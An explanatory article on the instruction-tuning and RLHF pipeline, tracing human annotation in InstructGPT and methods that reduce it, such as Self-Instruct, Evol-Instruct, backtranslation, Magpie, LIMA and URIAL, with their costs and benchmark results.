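# How far human annotation can be reduced in instruction tuning, and whether the standard alignment pipeline will last

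## What is the standard pipeline, and where does human annotation enter it?

To make an AI assistant, developers start with a language model that can only continue text and train it on instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer requests. This stage is called instruction tuning. It is usually followed by preference training, in which people, or increasingly other models, judge which of several responses is better, and the model is trained to produce responses like the preferred ones. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These two stages make up the standard pipeline for aligning language models, which means making them behave as developers and users intend.

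The pipeline took its familiar form in InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in early 2022. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained with the same methods and slightly different data collection. InstructGPT is weak by present standards, but OpenAI documented the human work behind it in unusual detail. Lambert (2026) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of the most complex models since then have not released full accounts of their training.

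### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, much of it from the web. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. It generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it, and repeating. It continues an instruction as it would any other text, and the most likely continuation of a question may well be another question, since quizzes and worksheets are full of them. Lambert's example is "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

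GPT-3 often behaved this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, shows GPT-3's output for a prompt that defines "serendipity" and requests a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote three more definitions, each followed by the same request. For a question about the purpose of a list in some Python code, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, though it did answer that prompt about half the time. A base model can answer, but not reliably, because whether it does depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles.

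Careful prompting exploits this. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for text to put before a user's request that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. The best text helped, but not enough to match InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

Much of the knowledge is present before any of this training. In an example from Lambert, a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 receives the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues into fragments of web pages, while the tuned model Tülu 3 gives the name and the dates in office, then stops. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used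 less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

### Demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers on which outputs were better and which text was sensitive. Those who passed wrote demonstrations, which are examples of how the model should respond to a given instruction.

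At first the contractors had to write the instructions as well as the responses, because people using plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their prompts as instructions. After OpenAI put a first tuned model into its test interface, customers began to supply prompts too. The final training set for this stage held 12,725 prompts, 11,295 from contractors and 1,430 from customers. The contractors wrote less than that count suggests, because they often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made multiple training items from it by sampling different sets of examples. The responses were also short, with a median of 18 tokens on the contractors' prompts.

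Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the other common name for instruction tuning, makes these responses more probable. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ consisting of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training reduces the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, and $p_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model assigns to the $j$-th token of the response, given the instruction and all earlier response tokens. The logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30, so the least probable tokens in a demonstration add the most.

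Pretraining uses the same sum over every token. Instruction tuning normally leaves out the instruction tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open resources, does this by multiplying each token's term by 1 if the token is in the response and by 0 otherwise. This is only a convention, and *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the instruction tokens too. When they are left out, the model is trained to produce only the responses, which makes the quality of the responses important.

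The source of the instructions matters too. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred these models to the one trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations in fewer than 30% of comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the academic collections' lean towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test prompts came from the same customers, which favoured the model trained on demonstrations, but the aim was to serve such customers.

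### Comparisons and the reward model

Preference data records people's judgements of which answers are better, because telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 training prompts, 26,584 of which came from customers. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the whole set contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers discarded ties. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time where the researchers measured it.

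A reward model extends these judgements to responses that nobody has ranked. OpenAI's was a language model of 6 billion parameters with a new output layer, which took in a prompt and a response and returned a single number. The link between such numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge will prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$:

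$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose two responses score 1.5 and 0.5. Then $e^{1.5}$ is about 4.48 and $e^{0.5}$ about 1.65, so the probability that the first response wins is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. Training reduces a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose the first response, the loss is 0.31 and the scores move a little further apart. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is 1.31 and a larger correction moves the scores towards each other. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%, because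 only the difference between the scores matters.

The model treats every choice as a noisy measurement on a single underlying scale, so it cannot distinguish two labellers who disagree because they value different things from one labeller who is inconsistent. OpenAI's reward model predicted the choices of the contractors it was trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of contractors left out of its training with 70%. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, though all of them came from the same small pool.

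### Reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the instruction-tuned model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the instruction-tuned model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI used 31,144 prompts here, all from customers and none with human labels, and ran 256,000 such rounds. Training did not require contractors to judge these responses, so most of the judging in the 2022 pipeline was already done by a model trained on human judgments.

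The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from the prompt set $D$ and responses $y$ generated by the current model $\pi_\phi$, which has weights $\phi$. The term $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability this model assigns to the whole response. The reward model produces the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, and its weights $\theta$, which are separate from those in the supervised loss, are now fixed. The model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model from the start of this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

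The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy, and a high score may no longer indicate a good answer when a response is very different from those it was trained on. OpenAI set $\beta$ at 0.02. If the current model makes a response ten thousand times likelier than the starting model did, the logarithm of that ratio is 9.2 and the penalty is 0.18 points. That is about the difference in score between two responses when a judge would prefer the better one 55% of the time. With $\beta$ at 2, the penalty for the same change would be 18 points and the model could hardly change; with $\beta$ at 0, there would be no penalty. Human ratings were poor at both settings and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. For the final InstructGPT models, OpenAI also added a term to the objective for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because the models had otherwise become worse on several academic benchmarks.

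Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest models, supervised tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### The ledger of human inputs

Pipelines have grown since InstructGPT. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, mostly synthetic (written by models), and about a million preference pairs. It then added reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking a response, for example against a known answer. Lambert describes later recipes that run many rounds or train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. A list of what people contribute therefore needs entries that InstructGPT's pipeline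 didn't have.

| Human input | What people supply | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The requests on which the model trains | Contractors wrote most of those for demonstrations; customers supplied most of those for comparisons and all of those for reinforcement learning |
| Responses | Answers for the model to imitate | Contractors' demonstrations |
| Preference labels | Judgements of which response is better | Contractors' rankings on 33,207 prompts |
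| Scoring criteria | Rules for what counts as better | Researchers' labelling instructions and their answers in a shared chat room |
| Written principles | A document on desired behaviour that training uses directly | None |
| Checks | Known answers, tests and programs that grade responses | None in the reward |
| Evaluation | Judgements of the finished model | Contractors' ratings, including some from people who had produced no training data |

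Human annotation in the ordinary sense includes instructions, responses, labels and scoring criteria. A developer with no annotators would still need people for a different kind of work: providing principles, checks and evaluation.

Scoring criteria are a small part of a dataset but have a wide effect. OpenAI's researchers told the contractors labelling training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed the order for the final evaluations. They had also told contractors to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin.

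Whether a model can replace human annotators at a given point in the pipeline also depends on what their judgement is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or hold some authority to decide because they represent the public. OpenAI screened its contractors partly by their agreement with its researchers, which fits the first role, and a model that applied the researchers' criteria faithfully could in principle fill it. To fill the second role, a model would have to provide accurate evidence. The third depends on who the annotators are, so even a model that predicted their votes perfectly would not have their authority.

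### Two separate questions

The first question is how much of this work machines can do. It matters because collecting human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, by Lambert's estimate. Models can already write instructions from a few human examples, and they can label comparison pairs. The second question is whether the pipeline itself, a sequence of imitation, comparison and reward, will last or is one stage in a changing design.

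Answering one question does not answer the other. A pipeline in which models write every instruction, response and label needs no annotators, but it still compresses everything people might care about into one score and trains a model to raise it. If that is a poor way to convey what people want, automating it saves money without fixing the problem. An AI labeller instructed to reward humility might well have produced the same hedging about the pumpkin. Conversely, comparisons might turn out to be the best available signal, and labels on contested matters of value might have to come from a representative group of people because, on Coyne's account of authority, nobody else has the standing to give them. Such a pipeline would need annotators indefinitely, but that would not be a flaw.

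Some experiments likewise concern the pipeline's cost, and others its design. If AI labels train as good a model as human labels, they could lower the cost without changing the design. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, changes the design but needs just as many labels.

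## How do models write their own instruction data?

In late 2022, two research groups showed that, given a handful of human examples, a model could write nearly all the instructions and answers for instruction tuning. Later methods reduced human input in other parts of the process, and by 2024 one method needed no human examples.

### From 175 tasks to 52,445 instructions

In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used untuned GPT-3 to generate instruction data, then tuned GPT-3 on that data. They and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks as examples for GPT-3 to generate more from. Each seed had an instruction and one worked example, called an instance. An instance always has an output, and it has an input if the task needs one. For example, an instruction to sort a list needs a list as input, but a request for ways to save water needs no input.

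GPT-3 then wrote new instructions. The prompt asked for a series of tasks, listed eight instructions numbered 1 to 8, and ended with "Task 9:". Base models are good at continuing numbered lists, so GPT-3 supplied a ninth task and usually several more. Six of the eight instructions in each prompt came from the human seeds, and the other two came from GPT-3's earlier output, to add variety.

GPT-3 then wrote instances of each task. For most tasks it wrote the input first and then the output. This worked badly for classification tasks, where the output is one of a few labels. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every instance would have had the same label. The researchers therefore had GPT-3 identify the classification tasks, using 31 sorted instructions as examples. For these tasks it listed the possible labels first and then wrote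 an input to fit each one.

Last came filtering. The program admitted a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual balanced score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

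Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea". "Write a short poem about the sea" shares all six words with it and scores 12/13, or 0.92, so the filter rejects it. "Write a letter to the mayor" shares three words, scores 0.5 and passes. "Compose some verses on the ocean" also passes, because the measure compares wording, not meaning. Other rules removed duplicates, instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and identical inputs with conflicting outputs.

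The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, or about 300 machine-written instructions for each human seed, for about $600 in OpenAI fees. One of the researchers checked 200 instructions with one instance each and found that 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input and 58% had a correct output. Only 54% met all three conditions. If that rate held throughout, about 28,000 instructions came with a sound instance, or 160 per seed, though a sample of 200 leaves a margin of about seven percentage points either way. Some failures were complete, as when GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code. For a task about finding the best-paid of several job candidates, it made up lists of consecutive numbers and answered "Highest salary".

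### Why partly wrong data still helped

Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on all of this, including the errors, for another $338. They tested it on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of academic language tasks with written instructions. They used ROUGE-L, here on a scale of 0 to 100, to measure the overlap between each response and a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before this tuning and 39.9 after it, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations.

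GPT-3's low starting score explains much of the gain. Before tuning, the model mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, and ROUGE-L penalises surplus words. An example with a wrong answer can still demonstrate what GPT-3 lacked, which was a response that addresses the instruction, takes a suitable form and ends. Most examples share this pattern, while their errors vary, so training probably reinforces the pattern much more than any particular mistake.

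Experiments with smaller samples fit this account. On the academic tasks, improvement levelled off after a few hundred instructions. A second test used 252 requests that the researchers wrote to resemble what users might ask about email, social media or programming. On that test, improvement continued for longer but almost stopped after 16,000 instructions.

GPT-3 could learn how to respond from wrong answers, but it learned more from correct ones. When the researchers kept the instructions and inputs but had a later InstructGPT model rewrite every output, GPT-3 tuned on the new version did 10% better on the user-style requests.

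### Fewer seeds and harder instructions

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, cut the number of seed examples to 15, which they estimate a person could write in about an hour. They took these from Super-NaturalInstructions, arranged them in five sets of three, and prompted the model with one set at a time to write a fourth example. The model generated instructions and inputs by random sampling for variety, then generated each output by always choosing the most probable token for accuracy. This gave 68,478 examples, or about 4,600 per seed. The model also paraphrased the instructions in looser language, which expanded the dataset to 240,670 examples.

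Quality was about the same as in Self-Instruct, with 113 of 200 checked examples correct. The researchers estimated that each example in the original set cost $0.02, compared with at least $0.50 for human annotation. At those rates, the 68,478 examples cost about $1,400, while human annotation would have cost at least $34,000.

Most of the human input was now indirect, however, because the model that wrote the data was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. Honovich and colleagues tested how much this mattered by varying which model wrote a set of 2,000 training examples. When text-davinci-002 wrote everything, the trained model scored 48.7 on a validation set. When untuned GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs, and text-davinci-002 only the outputs, the score was 44.2. When untuned GPT-3 wrote the outputs as well, the score fell to 4.1.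 GPT-3 often began with the right answer and then ran on into repetition or digression, so the trained model learned to do the same. Self-Instruct got usable outputs from the same base model, probably because its prompts included worked examples and its program cut GPT-3 off as soon as it began another task.

A base model can invent tasks, but it needs help to answer them properly. Neither method did much about difficulty. People seldom write hard instructions in bulk, because they tire and few annotators are experts. A model that imitates simple seeds also tends to write simple tasks. *WizardLM* (2023) addresses this with Evol-Instruct, in which a model repeatedly rewrites existing instructions. Five kinds of rewriting make an instruction harder: adding a constraint, asking about the subject in more depth, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning,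 or complicating the input, such as by adding a table or code. A sixth produces a new, rarer instruction in the same field. For example, a request to name three rivers might first be limited to rivers that cross a national border, then extended to ask for a ranking by the number of countries they pass through.

Each deepening could add only 10 to 20 words, because a set full of extremely complex instructions would harm the trained model. ChatGPT rewrote the instructions and answered the new ones. The program discarded a rewrite if ChatGPT judged that it added nothing, or if the answer was under 80 words and contained "sorry", a sign that ChatGPT could not handle the instruction. The researchers started with the 52,000 instructions of Alpaca, a Stanford project that had reused the Self-Instruct recipe with a stronger model. Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions and took 624,000 calls to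 ChatGPT.

The gain appeared mainly on hard instructions. Human judges compared the tuned model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, with ChatGPT. Over the whole test, the tuned model won 28.0% of comparisons and ChatGPT won 40.8%, but on the hardest instructions the tuned model won 42.9% and ChatGPT won 35.0%.

### Human text as the answer

In all these methods, a model writes the answers. The web already contains a great deal of good explanatory writing, so Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, instead used human-written passages as the answers and had a model write the question each passage would answer. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where a model produces source sentences to match real sentences in the target language.

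The method started from 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and responses. The researchers trained one copy of LLaMA on these pairs to predict the instruction from the response, then ran it on 502,000 passages from web pages. They trained another copy to predict the response from the instruction and had it rate the generated pairs on a five-point scale. In the main version, they kept only pairs rated at least 4.5, trained a new model on those and the human-written pairs, and used it to rate all the generated pairs again. After two rounds, 41,821 pairs remained, about one in twelve of those generated.

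Without this selection, training on the new pairs did not improve the model, no matter how many were added. Data with many errors helped a great deal in Self-Instruct, but those errors were of a different kind. GPT-3's wrong answers were still attempts to answer, whereas a web passage may be an advertisement or only loosely match the question the model generated for it, and then the pair doesn't demonstrate answering at all.

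With selection, the results compared well with those from human annotation. GPT-4 judged responses against those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The 33-billion-parameter backtranslation model won 80% of the time. A LLaMA model of the same size, trained on 161,000 human-annotated examples from Open Assistant, the volunteer project that had also supplied the seeds, won 67%. Li and colleagues also measured how quickly the win rate $w$ rose with the number of examples $N$, by fitting

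$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

to models trained on different amounts of data. The coefficient $\alpha$ was 6.95 for backtranslation and 4.43 for Open Assistant, so the same proportional increase in data raised the win rate about 1.6 times as much. Annotation on a much larger scale was still ahead. Meta's own LLaMA 2 chat model, with 1.4 million annotated examples, won 93%, and backtranslation on the same 70-billion-parameter base won 88%.

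### An empty user turn

*MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removed the seeds. Chat models are trained on conversations in which fixed markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Software normally puts the user's message after the marker that opens the user's turn, but Magpie sends the model only the marker. The model continues the text by writing a user's request, because requests followed that marker in its training data. Magpie then sends the request back to the model as a normal user message and records the answer. Repeating this with random sampling produces as many different request-answer pairs as the researchers want.

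Xu and colleagues found that Magpie produced good instructions even from models that were tuned with the instruction tokens excluded from the loss. They suggest that such models still implicitly memorize instructions from their tuning data.

The researchers obtained 3 million examples from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's family of tuned models, and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version. Renting the hardware would cost about $360 for the first set and $1,100 for the second, or $0.12 and $1.10 per thousand examples. They then trained the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 300,000 filtered examples from the larger model. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT model as judge, the resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 25.1% against GPT-4 Turbo. Meta's official tuned version, trained on more than 10 million examples, had a win rate of 22.9%.

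Magpie generates mostly everyday requests, because those are what its source model predicts. Over half the instructions were requests for information, and few called for reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Magpie model scored 48% and Meta's official version scored 72%. Adding 150,000 generated examples in mathematics, code and reasoning raised the Magpie model's score to 63%.

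| Method | Human-written starting material | Writer of the instructions | Writer of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues | 175 tasks | Untuned GPT-3 | Untuned GPT-3 |
| Unnatural Instructions, Honovich and colleagues | 15 examples | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
| Evol-Instruct, *WizardLM* | The 175 Self-Instruct tasks, by way of Alpaca | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
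| Backtranslation, Li and colleagues | 3,200 pairs and 502,000 web passages | LLaMA, tuned on the pairs | People, on the web |
| Magpie, Xu and colleagues | None | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct |

A smaller number in the second column does not always mean less human work overall. Magpie needs no seed examples because its source model has already been instruction-tuned, with whatever human data Meta used. Self-Instruct needed more seeds, but it is the only one of the five in which an untuned model wrote both the instruction and the response for every example.

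### Generating data for a chosen field

Magpie's user requests cover whatever people commonly ask, so they are little use as training data for a specialist field such as financial analysis. The usual solutions are expert-written seeds or a collection of specialist documents. *DS²-INSTRUCT* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) starts from a description of the task instead. A tuned model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, lists 50 keywords for the field, then extends the list over 100 rounds with both the basics a learner would need first and advanced topics. It then writes an instruction for each combination of one or two keywords with a level of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research that runs from remembering facts to creating something new.

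To check quality without human review, a program has the model answer each instruction several times. It keeps the instruction only if the most common final answer appears in at least a set share of the attempts, and it uses that answer as the training response. This removes ambiguous questions and questions the model answers inconsistently, but it can't remove a mistake the model makes every time.

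The method still uses some documents, because the model also draws keywords from passages in the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes scientific papers, court opinions and Wikipedia. Results were clearly worse without this step. However, the method does not require anyone to assemble a specialist collection.

The researchers compared it with a version of Self-Instruct that used human-written seeds from each field, giving both methods 6,000 examples per task. Mistral 7B's average score on seven benchmarks in finance, medicine, science, logic and mathematics rose from 9.7% without tuning to 20.3% with Self-Instruct and 37.8% with the new method. Those figures overstate the benefit of both methods. Untuned Mistral scored 8.6% on one of the benchmarks, GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options on which guessing would score 25%. It was evidently failing to give answers in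 a form that the test could recognise, so much of its improvement was probably in format, as with GPT-3 in 2022. The stronger Qwen2.5-7B is a better guide to what the data adds. Its average rose from 48.9% to 51.7% with Self-Instruct and 55.0% with the new method, but its GPQA score hardly changed.

Checks of the generated data show that models now write valid responses more often. One of the researchers judged over 90% of the responses valid in the two fields reviewed, compared with 58% of GPT-3's outputs in Self-Instruct.

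### Which models write the best instructions?

Small open models can also run the original Self-Instruct recipe, but with much weaker results. In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) gave its 175 seed tasks to three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and had each write 15,000 instructions. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from four automatic quality scores, to improve the inputs and outputs the models wrote. The abstract reports substantial improvements on 63–66% of tasks, but the average gains were tiny. For LLaMA 2 7B, the ROUGE-L score on the 119 academic tasks rose from 6.04 with plain Self-Instruct to 6.16 with reinforcement learning. Tuned GPT-3 had scored 39.9 on the same benchmark. Writing the instructions alone took about 20 days on one processor.

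Poor data does not seem to explain the gap. Reviewers judged 58% to 65% of the small models' outputs correct, a share at least as high as GPT-3's. The cause is more likely the models trained on the data, or how the researchers tuned and tested them.

Larger models do not always write better instructions. In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same starting instructions using the Evol-Instruct method. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered both sets, so only the model writing the instructions differed. On a test of compliance with precise constraints, such as length limits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.5% after training on the smaller model's instructions and 34.6% after training on the larger model's. On school mathematics, it scored 67.1% and 64.2%, respectively. The smaller model's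 instructions gave better results for most of the models and tests, but the larger model's did better on one test of code generation.

Hui and colleagues attribute this to how the models choose words. The larger model concentrates more probability on its first choice of token, while the smaller model samples from a wider range and produces more varied and more difficult instructions. By the third round, however, nearly 70% of the smaller model's general instructions counted as "very hard", and models trained on them got worse at following instructions and writing code.

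*Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that larger models do not necessarily write better training answers than smaller ones from the same family. It attributes this to compatibility, since a good answer may be of limited use to a base model if it is too unlike what that model would produce. Developers therefore cannot choose a model to write answers by its benchmark scores alone, and have to try training the base model on its answers.

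### Machine-written against human-written data

A fair comparison would use the same base model and the same number of examples, changing only who wrote them. Two of the early experiments come close. Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 separately on 50,000 examples from each of two human-curated collections of academic tasks. On the 252 user-style requests, both models did much worse than the one trained on GPT-3's own data. Honovich and colleagues trained one copy of an 11-billion-parameter model on 64,000 machine-written examples and another on 64,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained on machine-written examples scored higher on three of five measures, by as much as 42.0 to 34.6 on a test of elementary language skills. The two models tied on the fourth measure, and the one trained on machine-written examples scored lower, 51.9 to 54.0, on the test drawn from Super-NaturalInstructions.

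Academic tasks are a weak comparison, though, because they had also done far worse than OpenAI's much smaller set of demonstrations. Real users' requests are a harder test, and they cost little to collect because people write them anyway. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) took 453,889 of them from a public log of chatbot conversations and had open models write new answers. The *WizardLM* experiments compared a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 machine-written Evol-Instruct examples with Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. ChatGPT had written the answers in both sets, so they differed mainly in their instructions. Human judges preferred the Evol-Instruct model by 3.8 percentage points on the test set from Vicuna's developers. They preferred it by 12.4 points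 on a test that its own developers had built to include more hard requests, which makes that figure less safe to rely on.

Magpie's lead over human-written requests was larger, but the comparison was less controlled because the datasets also differed in size and in who wrote the answers. The model trained on 300,000 Magpie examples scored 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2, and one trained on 652,000 real conversations from WildChat scored 14.6%. In the same experiments, a model trained on 100,000 examples that Llama 3 8B Instruct had written by the Self-Instruct method scored only 7.2%, so machine-written data is not always better than human-written data.

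The most recent comparison, *HSS-Synth* (2026), controls for dataset size. It generates questions for existing texts in the humanities and social sciences, as in backtranslation. It then trains the untuned Qwen3-8B separately on 230,000 of these examples and on each of 14 leading open datasets, cut to the same size. The model trained on *HSS-Synth* data had the highest average score of these across 16 benchmarks and nearly matched the official tuned Qwen3-8B. However, different models wrote the datasets, so the choice of model may have contributed to the lead as well as the method.

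None of these experiments compares machine-written data with an equal number of demonstrations by screened and instructed contractors like those used to train InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues came closest when they included the early InstructGPT model in their test of user-style requests, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much data it trained that model on. If responses with minor flaws count as acceptable, the InstructGPT model's share of acceptable responses was five percentage points higher than that of the GPT-3 trained on data it had written itself.

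## How few human-written examples are enough?

Self-Instruct generated tens of thousands of instructions, but improvement on academic tasks levelled off after the first few hundred. If a few hundred examples produce most of the improvement, people could write good ones by hand. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried this with 1,000 examples in *LIMA* and proposed a reason why so few might be enough.

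"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment training then "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue text as a forum post, an exam paper or a help page. On this view, tuning selects the style of a helpful assistant and adds almost nothing to what the model knows or can do. A small set of examples should then be enough, because selecting a format takes much less information than learning a skill.

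### A thousand examples

Three websites supplied 750 of the examples: 400 questions with answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The researchers wrote another 200 examples themselves and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wanted varied questions but answers in a uniform style. They kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it had a score of at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and avoided the first person.

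Zhou and colleagues tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples, with no preference training, and called the result LIMA. Crowd workers compared its responses with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or called a tie in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

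These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. The test may also have been a little easy for LIMA, because members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 prompts and had been in close contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts.

More examples of the same kind did not help. When the researchers tuned a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its responses stayed flat. Dropping the quality filters lowered the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. But adding a few examples of a missing kind made a large difference. The original 1,000 examples included no extended conversations, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46.

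### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had the tuned model Llama 2 Chat answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base version of Llama 2 the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about its size. The two models' choices differed mainly on words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and they differed less often later in the answer.

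If the difference is largely a matter of such words, a prompt might supply them. Lin and colleagues wrote one, URIAL, which describes a helpful and honest assistant and then gives three questions with answers. Each answer starts by engaging with the question, lists its points where that suits, and ends with a friendly summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, and the model's weights do not change.

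GPT models rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the URIAL prompt, compared with 4.44 for the official tuned version. The base Llama 2 70B with URIAL also scored higher than its tuned version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama 2 7B scored lower, 4.33 to 4.47. Lin and colleagues did not recommend the prompt as a general replacement for tuning, and thought that mathematics and coding might still need tuning.

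*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later reported less favourable results on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Model | Base version with URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
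| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL came close to matching tuning on the first two models, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, but fell well behind on the newer or stronger ones. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the tuned 70B model gained 1.5 points while the prompted base model lost 0.7. URIAL's early success was therefore partly due to the tuned models of 2023 being easier to match.

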